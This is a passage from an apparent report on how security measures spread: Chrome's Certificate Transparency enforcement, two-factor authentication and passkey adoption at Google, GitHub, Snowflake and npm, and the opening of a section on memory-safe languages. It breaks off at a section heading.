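Kerschbaumer and colleagues oppose blocking all HTTP sites because people would permanently lose access to valuable material on old websites. They suggest that browsers could keep opening HTTP sites created before a fixed date and refuse those created later. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell how old a site is, and a list of old HTTP sites would be hard to compile without collecting people's browsing histories. Chrome's prompt is less drastic than blocking because visitors can still continue to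 an HTTP site of any age.

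## Certificate Transparency and the enforcement that spread it

Google's engineers proposed Certificate Transparency (CT), the public logging of certificates, after the DigiNotar break-in of 2011. Google pressured certificate authorities (CAs) to adopt CT much as it pressured the owners of HTTP sites, starting with a mild penalty and ending years later with a full-page warning. CAs were easier to pressure because there were only dozens of them, and a CA has almost nothing to sell if Chrome rejects its certificates. By early 2018, CT covered most encrypted traffic in Chrome, although most website owners had done nothing to adopt it.

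### How a certificate gets into a log

When a website owner orders a certificate, the CA checks that the owner controls the domain and prepares a precertificate. This is a version of the final certificate without the logs' timestamps and with a marker that makes browsers reject it. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp, which commits the log's operator to including the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. The CA adds these timestamps to the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the owner. The precertificate is necessary because the final certificate has to contain the timestamps, so the logs must issue them before it exists.

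When someone visits the site, the browser checks that the promises carry valid signatures from logs on its approved list. Anyone can download a log and search it for suspicious certificates, as security researchers and browser makers do. Website owners can subscribe to a service that alerts them when a new certificate for their domain appears. An owner who finds a certificate they never ordered can ask the CA to cancel it, and browser makers can stop trusting a CA that misbehaves.

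A log also has to be able to prove that it kept its promises and has not altered earlier entries. It does this with a Merkle tree, a structure made of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can in practice find two pieces of data with the same one. With four certificates, the tree looks like this:

```
              Root = hash(H12 + H34)
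              /                    \
     H12 = hash(H1 + H2)    H34 = hash(H3 + H4)
        /        \             /        \
       H1        H2           H3        H4
       |         |            |         |
    Cert 1    Cert 2       Cert 3    Cert 4
```

The log signs the root and publishes it. To let a monitor confirm that certificate 3 is in the log, the log supplies two hashes, H4 and H12. The monitor computes H3 from the certificate itself, combines it with H4 to get H34, and combines H12 with H34 to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the certificate is in the tree. The monitor doesn't need to see the other three certificates. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of two billion certificates needs about 31 hashes. Many logs now exceed that size, according to *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025).

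A similar proof shows that a newer version of the tree contains everything in an older one. In February 2017, an outside researcher's monitoring program detected that a log run by the security company Venafi had published two inconsistent versions of its tree after an outage at Amazon's cloud service. Google disqualified the log from that point on, which affected an estimated 2,000 certificates at most.

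Browsers generally skip these proofs. Requesting one from a log would reveal to the log's operator which site the user was visiting. Eric Rescorla, formerly of Mozilla, points out in Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* that browsers check only the promise and trust the log's operator to keep it. A dishonest CA that colluded with the operators of two logs could therefore still fool a visitor. Chrome partly closes this gap by checking a small sample of promises against Google's own records, but the check happens after the visit and depends on trusting Google.

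### Why CAs had no reason to volunteer

Logging made work for CAs and brought them no revenue. It did not make a CA's own customers safer either, because an attacker who failed at one CA could try another. Its main effect on a CA was to expose its mistakes, which Rescorla calls "not really a selling point". In the model of waiting, the benefit to each adopter stayed close to zero however many others adopted, so there was no tipping point. Without a penalty or a subsidy, CAs would probably have waited indefinitely.

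Google planned for Chrome to reject unlogged certificates, but not immediately, because users would have left a browser that blocked much of the web. Rescorla compares this to playing chicken with the CAs. To make the threat credible, Google first had to get enough CAs to log their certificates that rejecting the rest would break few sites.

Two compromises made logging easier for CAs. The CAs did not have to run logs, because Google and others would, and they did not have to wait for proof of inclusion before issuing a certificate. If a log published a new tree once a day and each certificate had to carry its proof, the average customer would wait about 12 hours for a certificate that CAs could otherwise issue in seconds or minutes. Accepting a log's promise to include the certificate later removed that delay, but provided the weaker security that Rescorla criticises.

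### Three stages of enforcement

Google started with extended-validation (EV) certificates, for which the CA checks the owner's legal identity. Chrome used to display the owner's legal name next to the address of a site with one. In September 2013 Google announced that Chrome would stop showing the name if the certificate had no proof of logging, and the rule took effect in January 2015. Visitors saw no warning. Stark and colleagues found that most CAs did not begin to include proof of logging in their EV certificates until the month before the deadline, although they had known about it for more than a year. This is strong evidence that they acted because of the deadline and that the announcement alone was not enough.

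Google protected existing certificates by giving Chrome a list of those already in the logs. The list covered more than 70% of EV connections at first, and Chrome never removed the company name from more than 4% of them. A few CAs ignored the rule. Verizon's Cybertrust business issued 8,556 EV certificates between January 2015 and July 2018, and only six contained promises from logs to include them. Earlier research suggests that users may not notice when the name is missing. The penalty probably worked on most CAs because the name was a large part of what they charged extra for.

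The next requirement applied to a single company, Symantec, which was one of the largest CAs. In 2015 Google found that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more using only the logs "and a few minutes of work". Another audit by Symantec found 164 further certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016.

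When Chrome began enforcing the requirement that autumn (described in SSLMate's *CT Redaction in Chrome 53*), it rejected the certificates of several large public websites. Symantec had let customers remove full domain names from the certificates it logged, so that companies could keep the names of internal systems private. These sites had chosen that option by accident. Stark and colleagues found that CT problems caused 1.2% of all certificate errors in Chrome in early September 2016, and 0.3% five weeks later, after most of the sites had fixed the problem.

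In January 2017 a message to a Mozilla discussion group reported more questionable Symantec certificates. The investigation found that Symantec had let several organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations. *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017) said that Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016 from about April 2018, and all certificates from Symantec's old systems from about October 2018. Compulsory logging had begun on 1 June 2016, so the certificates Chrome rejected first were those that outsiders had been least able to inspect. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert instead of building new systems, and other CAs now knew that size would not protect them.

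Google first planned to require logging of all new certificates in 2017. When it announced this, many CAs had not logged a single certificate, according to The SSL Store's *Google Chrome to Require Certificate Transparency in 2017*. The final rule covered certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Chrome began enforcing it in late July with a full-page warning. Google exempted older certificates, so owners did not have to replace them, but a dishonest CA could backdate a new certificate to avoid logging it.

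### Who complied, and why

Stark and colleagues measured how well this worked. Six of the eight authors worked at Google and one at Cloudflare, the two companies that had done most to promote CT, and the traffic figures come from Chrome data that outsiders can't check. Amann and colleagues used separate scans and also credited large companies with much of CT's adoption.

In the week ending 1 February 2018, 71.1% of HTTPS requests in Chrome met its logging policy, as did 63.2% of connections, each of which can carry many requests. Chrome then penalised unlogged certificates on only about 15% of connections, so much of the logging went beyond what Chrome required, although some CAs were preparing for the general rule. Compliance was lower when measured by website. Among sites with working HTTPS, 54.0% of the 10,000 most popular complied, as did 36.0% of those on a list of about 1.9 million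 sites that Chrome users visited.

The researchers then looked for features of the compliant sites that might explain why they complied. A site can have more than one of these features.

| Feature of the compliant site | 10,000 most popular sites | 1.9 million sites visited by Chrome users |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare obtained the certificate | 42.4% | 26.6% |
| A Symantec CA issued the certificate | 26.8% | 37.7% |
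| The site had an EV certificate | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| GlobalSign issued the certificate | 10.3% | 12.3% |

Three of the four features trace back to Chrome. Chrome already had rules for Symantec and EV certificates, and GlobalSign, another CA, began logging everything in autumn 2017 because the general rule was coming. Those three features account for at most half of the compliant popular sites and about two-thirds on the longer list. Cloudflare logged every certificate it served, even though no browser required this for most of its sites. This is the clearest voluntary adoption in the history of CT, but Cloudflare had invested in the system and handled certificates for a very large number of customers. The table relies on certificate features because the researchers did not ask CAs or website owners about their reasons.

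In the week ending 2 September 2018, after the general rule took effect, Chrome required logging on 42.6% of HTTPS connections, and 99.5% of those complied. Because Chrome blocks connections that don't comply, the high rate is better evidence that CAs were able to comply than that they wanted to. Eight of the ten websites that caused the most CT errors that week belonged to governments, and all ten used certificates with no promises from any log.

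Users often ignored the warnings. In the week ending 2 July 2018, they clicked through 47.8% of CT warnings, compared with 28.0% of all certificate warnings that Chrome let them bypass and 4.9% of warnings about phishing or malicious software. The CT warning looked almost the same as other certificate warnings, and the researchers could not explain why users clicked through it more often. One possible reason is that CT errors tended to appear on banking and government sites, which people needed to use and had little reason to doubt.

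Stark and colleagues read 75 discussions of CT errors on Google's help forum, which give some idea of the risk to the browser maker. In 19% of them, users mentioned that the site worked in another browser, and one user had downloaded a rival browser and was starting to like it. Many of the complaints came from a 2016 bug that made outdated copies of Chrome reject properly logged certificates, so they are good evidence of how people react to CT errors but not of how often CT itself caused trouble.

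### What made the rollout manageable

Stark and colleagues attribute much of Certificate Transparency's spread to the small number of organisations that had to act. Once a CA changed its systems, its customers received compliant certificates at their next renewal. Key pinning, which also protected sites against wrongly issued certificates, required each website owner to act, and so few did that Chrome decided to drop it.

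The stages also limited the damage from mistakes. When the option to remove domain names caused errors for one CA's customers, other CAs could learn from it before the rule reached them. Google could also vary its response when a log failed. It could fully distrust a log whose key had been stolen, but after a minor technical failure it could reject only new promises from the log and still honour the old ones. Without this choice, a single fault at a busy log could have forced thousands of websites to replace their certificates. In February 2018, disqualifying two logs, one run by Google and one by Symantec, would have made the certificates of 458 of the 10,000 most popular sites invalid in Chrome.

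All of this needed sponsors with money and engineers. Google wrote the original standard, ran logs, built the checks into Chrome and accepted the risk of losing users. Mozilla's experience suggests that a smaller organisation would have struggled to do this. Mozilla had built a trial version of the checks by 2018, but they slowed Firefox, and it left them switched off for more than a year. Some of its developers doubted that CT's security benefits justified the work.

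### Apple and Firefox

Apple enforced logging next. In June 2018, its engineers told CAs that the rule would cover certificates issued after 15 October that year (Spann and Basile, *Apple Program Updates*, 2018). DigiCert's *Apple Announces Certificate Transparency Requirement* (2018) noted that the rule applied across Apple's operating systems, so it also affected apps that connect to a server without opening a browser. Most CAs had just prepared for Chrome, so the additional work was probably small.

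For several years Apple and Google had different policies. Google required at least one promise from a Google log and one from another operator's log. Wilson (2021) announced in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update* that Apple would count no more than one or two promises from any single operator, depending on the certificate's lifetime, and would favour no particular company. Google stopped requiring a promise from one of its own logs in April 2022. Hardenize's *Chrome removes one Google log requirement from CT policy* welcomed the change because Google's logs were no longer a single point of failure, at least in theory.

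Firefox began enforcing Certificate Transparency on desktop computers only in February 2025, more than six years after Chrome and Apple. Mozilla saved work by using Google's list of approved logs. Asked about Rescorla's criticisms, Keeler did not fundamentally disagree but pointed out that Firefox could skip the Merkle tree and just check the logs' signatures. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) reports that Firefox for Android has since added the same check.

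In 2026 Google went beyond having Chrome reject unlogged certificates and required every CA that Chrome trusts to log all its public certificates, with a deadline of 15 June 2026. Previously, customers could ask some CAs not to log a certificate if they didn't mind browsers rejecting it. DigiCert told customers in *Logging public TLS/SSL certificates in to public CT logs* that they could no longer opt out.

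### Who runs the logs and pays for them

Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo hold most of the logged certificates, according to Ristić. A 2025 presentation by the Chrome team on transparency.dev listed three more operators, Geomys, IPng Networks and TrustAsia. Several of the eight are CAs and have their own reason to keep the logs running, because no CA can issue a usable certificate without promises from enough logs. Most CAs run no log and rely on logs run by others. Let's Encrypt, for example, accepts certificates from all trusted CAs and asks for sponsorship and donations to fund its logs, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*.

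Cost has been a barrier to new operators. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) put Let's Encrypt's annual cloud bill for its logs at close to seven figures. The older logs keep certificates in large databases, and Let's Encrypt had to buy powerful machines to serve monitors that read the entire log. One of its test logs failed when the database reached its maximum size of 16 tebibytes. The technical demands are also strict. DigiCert had to retire a log in 2023 because a single bit in one entry had changed.

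The engineer Filippo Valsorda proposed a cheaper design in 2023, now known as Static CT. These logs store their data in fixed files of 256 entries, which ordinary file storage can deliver cheaply, so they need no database to answer monitors' requests. They also add each certificate to the tree before returning a promise, which removes the risk of missing the 24-hour deadline. *The Sunlight CT log* (Valsorda, 2023) estimated that such a log would cost 2% to 10% as much as older logs. Ristić quotes Valsorda as saying that the first one costs about $10,000 a year.

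MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* disputes these figures. It calculates that storing 20 terabytes in an Amazon database would cost only $27,600 a year, and argues that the whole database system should cost no more than $100,000 to $200,000 on Amazon's cloud, or under $20,000 on dedicated hardware. MerkleMap monitors the logs and would have to adapt its software to the new design, so it has an interest in the older one. Let's Encrypt may have been able to spend less, but Aas attributes much of the bill to the machines needed to serve readers, which the storage price does not cover. By MerkleMap's lowest estimate, the older design would cost at most about twice as much as Valsorda's log.

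Let's Encrypt planned to shut its older logs on 28 February 2026 and now runs only the new type. Google at first required every certificate to carry a promise from at least one older log, in case the new software failed. DeBlasio (2025) proposed in *Discussion* to drop this condition after nine months, since three operators already had new-style logs that Chrome accepted. Small mistakes still occur, and in December 2025 Ayer (2025) warned in *Attention CAs* that ten CAs were issuing certificates that relied on logs some browsers or devices did not yet recognise.

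### Merkle Tree Certificates

The next version of CT builds logging into the certificate itself. Browsers need new signature schemes that a quantum computer can't break, but these have much larger keys and signatures. A browser opening a site receives several signatures, including those on the certificate chain and on the logs' promises, so larger ones would slow connections. They would also make the logs bigger, while shorter certificate lifetimes increase the number of entries.

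*Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, describes the alternative. Each CA keeps its own log of everything it issues and signs the root of the tree. Other organisations check the log and add their signatures. A certificate then consists of these signatures and a proof that its entry is in the tree, like the two hashes in the four-certificate example. Trzupek (2026) explains in *A Hands-On Implementation of Merkle Tree Certificates for the Post-Quantum Web* that one signed root can represent millions of certificates, so the browser receives only a short proof.

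A CA that follows this design can't issue a certificate without logging it, because the log entry is part of the certificate. The browser checks the proof itself instead of relying on a log's promise, which answers most of Rescorla's objection. The other organisations' signatures are still important, because a dishonest CA could otherwise show different versions of its log to different people.

Google announced in February 2026 that it had no immediate plan to let Chrome accept ordinary certificates with quantum-resistant signatures. In May, Clements invited organisations to apply from July to test a new type of quantum-resistant certificate with Chrome (*Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, 2026). On 3 December, Google said that it was working with CAs to make the new certificates available very early in 2027, and that most other major browsers had also announced support. Google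 had designed Certificate Transparency so that CAs did not have to run logs, because it needed their cooperation. Under the new design, a CA that wants to sell quantum-resistant certificates to websites with Chrome users will have to keep its own log.

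## Two-factor authentication: shared standards, defaults and user friction

Unlike Certificate Transparency, two-factor authentication requires every user to register a phone, an app or a hardware key, have it at hand at login, and find another way in after losing it. Google offered 2-Step Verification to all account holders in 2011, the year after the Aurora attack. In January 2018 Google disclosed that fewer than 10% of active accounts had it turned on.

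### Who bears the cost of a second step

Apart from the support costs and the nuisance, some users can't complete a second step. Google's *New research* (2019) describes an experiment in which 38% of users did not have access to their phone when Google asked them to confirm a login. Another 34% could not recall their secondary email address.

A shop or social network that turns such people away may lose them to a competitor that asks only for a password. European payment rules remove this disadvantage for the first mover in many online purchases by binding all competitors at once. Two-factor login is easier to start than signed email in another respect, because it protects the first service to adopt it even if no other service follows.

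The service may also lose little when someone steals an account. The harm from a stolen free email account falls mostly on its owner and on the friends who receive scam messages from it. Milka, the Google engineer who disclosed the 10% figure, also discussed how public opinion, measured in Google's user studies, may conflict with what login providers should do to protect accounts.

Google's compromise was to ask for extra proof only when a login looked suspicious, for example because it came from a new device or country. This protected people who had never enrolled in two-factor authentication, without adding a step to most logins. Its main weakness was that the available tests depended on what the user had registered. Someone who had never registered a phone got a weaker test, such as a question about where they had last logged in.

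### Why security keys and passkeys resist phishing

The most familiar second factor is a code sent by text message. An authenticator app on the phone can generate a similar code without a network connection. With an app prompt, the user taps "Yes" on the phone to approve a login. All three stop a thief who has only a stolen password, but a phisher who works in real time can get past any of them. The phisher sets up a fake login page and passes the victim's password to the real site as soon as the victim types it. When the real site asks for the second factor, the victim, who expects that request, types the code into the fake page or taps "Yes". Attackers can also send prompts repeatedly until a tired user approves one.

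Security keys, which are small devices that plug into a computer or connect wirelessly, avoid this by leaving the user nothing to hand over. Passkeys use the same method, which works as follows:

1. When the user registers with a website, the device creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that site's address. It keeps the private key and gives the site the public one.
2. At login, the site sends a random number, called a challenge.
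3. The browser tells the device the address of the site that it is really connected to.
4. The device looks for a private key belonging to that address. After the user touches or unlocks the device, it signs the challenge.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key.

Step 4 fails on a fake site, however convincing the page looks, because the device has no key for that address. A thief who breaks into the real site's database finds only public keys, which can't be used to log in.

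A security key is usually used after a password, and the user or employer has to buy it. A passkey needs no extra purchase. It replaces the password but still combines two factors, the device and the fingerprint, face scan or PIN that unlocks it. The protection is complete only if the site stops accepting weaker methods, because a phisher can ask for the password instead if the real site still accepts one.

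### Google's 2019 study of login challenges

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measured how well these methods worked against real attacks. Five of the seven researchers worked at Google and two at New York University. The team collected Google logins from early 2018 that other evidence had tied to attackers, and checked which challenge Google had presented and whether the attacker had passed it. The sample included 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to people using passwords stolen in bulk phishing, and 453 to attackers who had targeted 214 specific accounts.

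The table gives the share of challenges that the attacker did not pass.

| Challenge | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% | 100% | Both of the two recorded attacks |
| Prompt on the phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% | 94% | Too few cases |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | Too few cases |
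| Stating the phone number on record | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Stating the last login location | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |

Even a weak question stopped most bots, which are programs that try huge numbers of stolen passwords. Phishers could answer the same questions because they had often asked victims for the answers on the fake page. Prompts did better than text messages, probably because a prompt shows the type and location of the device trying to log in, while a text message contains only a code. Text codes can also stay valid for hours.

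The sample of security keys was tiny, so the 100% figures for bots and phishing have margins of error of 25 and 28 percentage points. The case for keys therefore rests much more on their design than on this study. Doerfler and colleagues also count an attack as stopped when the attacker gave up, and they warn that some bots only check whether a password is valid and never attempt the challenge, which would make the defences look stronger than they are. Across all challenges, and including accounts that never received one, Google's system blocked over 99.99% of automated attempts and 92% of attacks that began with phishing.

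The researchers also found that only 47.8% of people whose logins from an unfamiliar device or network triggered a challenge got in during the same session, although 97.3% did within a week. A few of these people were probably attackers, so the rates for legitimate users are somewhat higher. People who had chosen two-factor login got in on 88.2% of first attempts, slightly below the 89.5% for people who used only a password.

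This last result suggests that two-factor login is much less of a burden for people who expect it. But those people were volunteers, and users who are forced to enrol may do worse. Even the volunteers passed only 75% to 82% of the challenges that needed their phone, and 67% of those that needed a security key. A consumer service that read these numbers in 2019 had good evidence that a second factor worked, and equally good evidence that requiring it of everyone would annoy many customers.

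### What the FIDO Alliance had to agree on

Few people would buy a security key that hardly any website accepted, and few websites would support keys that hardly anyone owned. Keys were also of little use until browsers could pass messages between them and websites.

PayPal, Lenovo and four other firms formed the FIDO Alliance in 2012 to agree on a replacement for passwords, and announced it in 2013. Google and Microsoft joined that year, and Apple in 2020. The members had to settle design choices that each might otherwise have made differently. The private key and any fingerprint data would stay under the user's control and never go to the website. Each site would get a different key, so companies could not use the keys to track people across sites. Browsers, devices and websites would exchange messages in one format, and the alliance would test products and certify that they worked together.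 Members also promised not to enforce their patents against one another's use of the standard.

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for web pages, adopted the browser part of the standard in 2019. Public adoption was slow. Shamas (2026), the alliance's marketing chief, recalls just over 100 certified products and only a small number of deployments in 2016. Two practical problems remained even after the major browsers supported the standard. Users who lost a phone also lost the login keys stored on it and had to register again with every site, and a key on an iPhone was awkward to use on a Windows computer.

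On 5 May 2022 Apple, Google and Microsoft jointly announced that they would support an expanded version of the passwordless sign-in standard (Apple, 2022). Users would be able to reach their passkeys on many of their devices, including new ones, without registering again. They could also use a phone to log in on a nearby computer, whatever its operating system or browser. The firms expected to offer both features within about a year. The Record's *Google, Apple and Microsoft to expand support for passwordless sign-in standard* (2022) lists Android, Chrome, iOS, macOS and Safari among the products that would change.

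The adoption model recommends this kind of coordination, which here needed very few participants. Three firms controlled the software on nearly all phones and personal computers, so their agreement gave almost every user a suitable device at no extra cost. Each website could then add passkeys when it liked and keep the password as an option, so it risked no customers by going first.

Passkeys copied between devices are only as safe as the Apple, Google or other account that holds the copies. In the FIDO Alliance's 2026 survey, 39% of the organisations that reported technical or security obstacles were worried that users could export such passkeys. Half of the organisations using passkeys use both passkeys that stay on one device and passkeys that users can copy.

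### Passkey adoption in 2025 and 2026

The FIDO Alliance estimated that 5 billion passkeys were in use, up from about 3 billion in October 2025 (Expert Insights, *Passkeys Are Twice As Successful As Other Authentication Methods, Says FIDO*, 2025). The share of logins that use passkeys is more informative. The alliance (2025) collected figures from nine large services, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, PayPal and TikTok. On average, 93% of their accounts could use a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of logins used one.

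A year later, passkeys still accounted for a minority of logins. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports data from Dashlane, a password manager. Between July 2025 and June 2026, passkeys made up 28% of its users' logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay. The share of users who stored at least one passkey with Dashlane rose from 40% to 57%. People who install a password manager probably care more about security than most, so these figures are probably too high for the general public. They could also be too low, because Dashlane does not manage passkeys that its users keep with Apple or Google.

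Surveys report wider use. In the alliance's April 2026 survey of 11,000 consumers, 75% had enabled a passkey on at least one account, and 49% said they used passkeys whenever possible or most of the time. The login data suggest that many of them overestimated their use.

Employers show the same gap between having passkeys and using them. Of the 1,400 larger organisations in the alliance's survey, 68% were deploying or testing passkeys for staff, but 57% said their employees mostly logged in with a password, alone or with a code or prompt, and only 30% named a passkey-based method. The gap also exists among specialists. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) relays a survey by Okta and Yubico, a maker of security keys, in which 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys but 43% still logged in to work with a password.

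The organisations with no passkey plans for the next two years gave reasons that fit the model of waiting quite well. The most common, given by 24%, was that the technology and standards needed to mature. Another 21% thought their existing two-factor login was good enough, and 18% found the business case too weak.

Some evidence supports a business case for passkeys. The nine services reported that logging in with a passkey took 73% less time than other methods, and that login-related helpdesk incidents fell by up to 81%. In the 2026 survey, 35% of organisations that had begun using passkeys saw fewer password reset requests. (The survey's summary describes this as "35% reductions in helpdesk costs", but 35% is the share of organisations, not the size of the saving.) These figures all come from the alliance or its members, who have an interest in favourable results. Still, passkeys are the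 first form of two-factor login that could plausibly help a consumer service gain customers. According to the same survey, 47% of consumers are likely to abandon a purchase or login if they can't remember their password.

The coalition therefore made phishing-resistant login cheap and available almost everywhere, and voluntary use has since reached roughly a quarter of logins at the services that promote it most. Very few services have moved to require it. Muncaster names one, the Japanese internet company LY Corporation, which has given Yahoo Japan users until spring 2027 to move to passkeys.

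### Google's automatic enrolment

Google had more success with older methods once it stopped relying on users to opt in. In May 2021 it began switching on 2-Step Verification for accounts already set up for it. By February 2022 it had enrolled over 150 million people, according to *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022). It also required the second step for over 2 million YouTube creators.

Limiting the change to accounts that were ready for it avoided most of the trouble that the 2019 study had measured, because Google already had a way to reach these users. People who disliked the extra step could turn it off. For Google's users, the technology hardly changed between the years of under 10% adoption and the months in which 150 million people joined, but they no longer had to turn it on themselves.

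Kim reports a 50% fall in account compromises "among those users", which could mean that the same people suffered half as many compromises as before. SC Magazine's *Google mandatory two-step verification cut compromises in half* instead took it to mean that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as others. That comparison would be weaker evidence that enrollment helped, because people who had given Google a phone number were probably better protected to begin with. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* (2022) also notes that Google did not disclose how many accounts were compromised.

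Research by Microsoft's own staff in 2023 found a much larger effect than Google's halving, with a second factor cutting the risk of compromise among Microsoft's business customers by more than 99%. The two results may be compatible, because Google already challenged suspicious logins on accounts without a second step. The simplest attacks were therefore failing before the change, and those that remained were harder to stop.

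### GitHub's rule for code contributors

In May 2022, GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers store and share their code, announced that everyone who contributed code would need two-factor login by the end of 2023. Two-factor login had been optional, and about 16.5% of active users had it. Someone who takes over a programmer's account can slip malicious code into software that thousands of companies use, so most of the harm falls on strangers.

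GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2022) sets out how it planned to require two-factor authentication without overwhelming its support staff. It divided users into groups, giving priority to those whose accounts could do the most damage, such as people who published software packages or managed organisations. Each group got about 45 days' notice by email and through banners on the site. After the deadline, users could postpone enrolment for up to a week, which started only when they next logged in, so that people returning from holiday weren't locked out. After each group, GitHub checked how many people had failed to enrol, locked themselves out or asked for help, and it could change the size and timing of the next group.

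GitHub also asked users to test their second factor 28 days after setting it up. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that this check helped 25% of users reconfigure their accounts after a mistake or a lost device. Nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 enrolled. Support requests about two-factor login fell by a third even as use grew, and account recovery requests that needed much human attention fell by 54%. Users registered nearly 1.4 million passkeys within about nine months.

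The 95% figure measures compliance, since users who refused lost access to the site's features, and it covers only the groups GitHub selected. Among all active contributors, including people who only commented on others' work, two-factor use rose by 54%. GitHub published no figures on any reduction in stolen accounts, so the evidence that the rule improved security is indirect.

One of the main reasons firms leave two-factor login optional is fear that many users will be locked out and need help, yet GitHub enrolled millions of people while its support load shrank. GitHub was in an unusually strong position, because programmers are better than most people at following technical instructions, and a contributor can't easily move to a rival site when the project and all its other contributors are on GitHub. An online shop has neither advantage. RubyGems and PyPI, which distribute free software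 for two programming languages, and Amazon's cloud service tightened their own rules in the same period, and their users would also find it hard to leave.

### Rules that followed breaches

Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for large companies, let its customers choose whether to use two-factor login until thieves exploited accounts without it. In the spring of 2024 they logged in to these accounts with passwords that malware had stolen, in some cases years earlier. Investigators notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected, and the victims included AT&T, Ticketmaster and the bank Santander. The investigators found no sign that anyone had broken into Snowflake's own systems.

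Snowflake made two-factor login the default for new accounts from October 2024. It then announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025, and linked this to a voluntary pledge it had signed with the US government's cybersecurity agency. In May 2025 it began to require a second factor in its own web interface, but exempted logins from other companies' data tools until March 2026 (Snowflake, 2025). In October 2025, after customers complained that the timetable was too complex, it moved the last deadline again, from August to October 2026. The final stage, set out in Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*, covers all users and falls about two and a half years after the thefts.

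Some of the delay was technical. Many Snowflake accounts belong to programs that move data automatically, and a program can't approve a login on a phone. Customers had to switch these accounts to another kind of credential, such as a cryptographic key, before Snowflake could ban passwords for them.

Microsoft began switching on two-factor login by default for new business customers in 2019. In 2022 it reported 80% fewer compromises among organisations with these default settings than among its customers overall. Organisations with the defaults tend to be new or small, which may explain part of the difference. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian state hackers had entered its corporate network by guessing the password of an old test account with no second factor. That May it announced that everyone who manages resources on Azure, its cloud platform, would have to use two-factor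 login. It began enforcing this for the main administration websites in October 2024 and extended it to command-line tools from October 2025. Microsoft presented the rule as part of a broad security programme begun before the break-in, so the break-in may only have hastened it. Customers had little to gain from switching to a competitor, because Amazon was introducing a similar rule for its own cloud.

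GitHub tightened a two-factor rule it already had. It owns npm, the main site for distributing JavaScript packages, and by the end of 2022 it required two-factor login from maintainers of the most widely used packages. In September 2025, a phisher used a fake npm website to trick the maintainer of several very popular packages into giving up his password and a current login code. Within days, a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud was spreading through npm by stealing maintainers' credentials and publishing infected versions of their packages. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages.

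GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) announced that npm would phase out codes from authenticator apps in favour of FIDO methods and remove the option to skip the second factor when publishing from one's own computer. Access tokens that let programs publish would last at most seven days. GitHub had recently introduced a safer way for programs to publish, without a stored token. It had meant to let use of this method "grow organically", but wrote that attackers had changed its mind.

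The breaches at Snowflake's customers and on npm mostly affected when the companies required two-factor authentication and how strictly. In both cases the remedy already existed, but the company had left others to decide whether to use it. FIDO's standard gave npm a better alternative to codes, which a company in the same position in 2012 would not have had. npm has since begun to hold some changes for human approval. GitHub (2026) describes a setting, still optional, that lets a program submit a new version of a package but requires a maintainer to approve it with a second factor before anyone can install it. npm also automatically blocks the most important accounts from publishing for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code.

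## Memory-safe languages: evidence from firms' own bugs

Google and Microsoft moved toward memory-safe languages largely because of what they found in their own bug records. No browser maker or card network has demanded the change. Unlike two-factor login, it adds no step for users to refuse, because they never see which language a phone or browser is written in.

### A write past the end of a buffer

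A buffer is a block of memory that a program sets aside for data. These two lines of C set aside room for eight characters, which C numbers from 0 to 7, and then write to number 8:

```
char name[8];
name[8] = 'A';
```

A C compiler may print a warning, but it normally builds the program anyway. The letter A then overwrites whatever the program keeps next to the buffer. One stray letter may only crash the program. But if an attacker supplies the text and its length, the attacker can choose what gets overwritten, and may be able to make the program run code of their own. The same mistake in Rust looks like this (65 is the code for the letter A):

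```
let mut name = [0u8; 8];
name[8] = 65;
```

The Rust compiler will not build this program and reports that the length is 8 but the index is 8. It can catch the error because both numbers appear in the code. In most real programs the position depends on input, so the compiler adds a check that stops the program if the position is out of range. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an example from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Sumner's team moved Bun to Rust from Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer much as C does, and carried over an old off-by-one error. The Rust version stopped instead of writing past the end.

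Rust's compiler catches other memory errors before the program runs. One is use-after-free, in which a program releases a block of memory but keeps using it, even though the block may now hold something else. The compiler tracks which part of a program owns each block and rejects code that could use the block after its owner has released it.

Even careful programmers make memory errors in C and C++. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) describes a flaw in its Edge browser. The code correctly checked a position in a piece of text, but a later step could change the text's size, causing the program to write past the end. Moving the check closer to the write fixed the flaw, but Microsoft's engineers warned that simply tidying the code could bring it back.

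### What the switch costs

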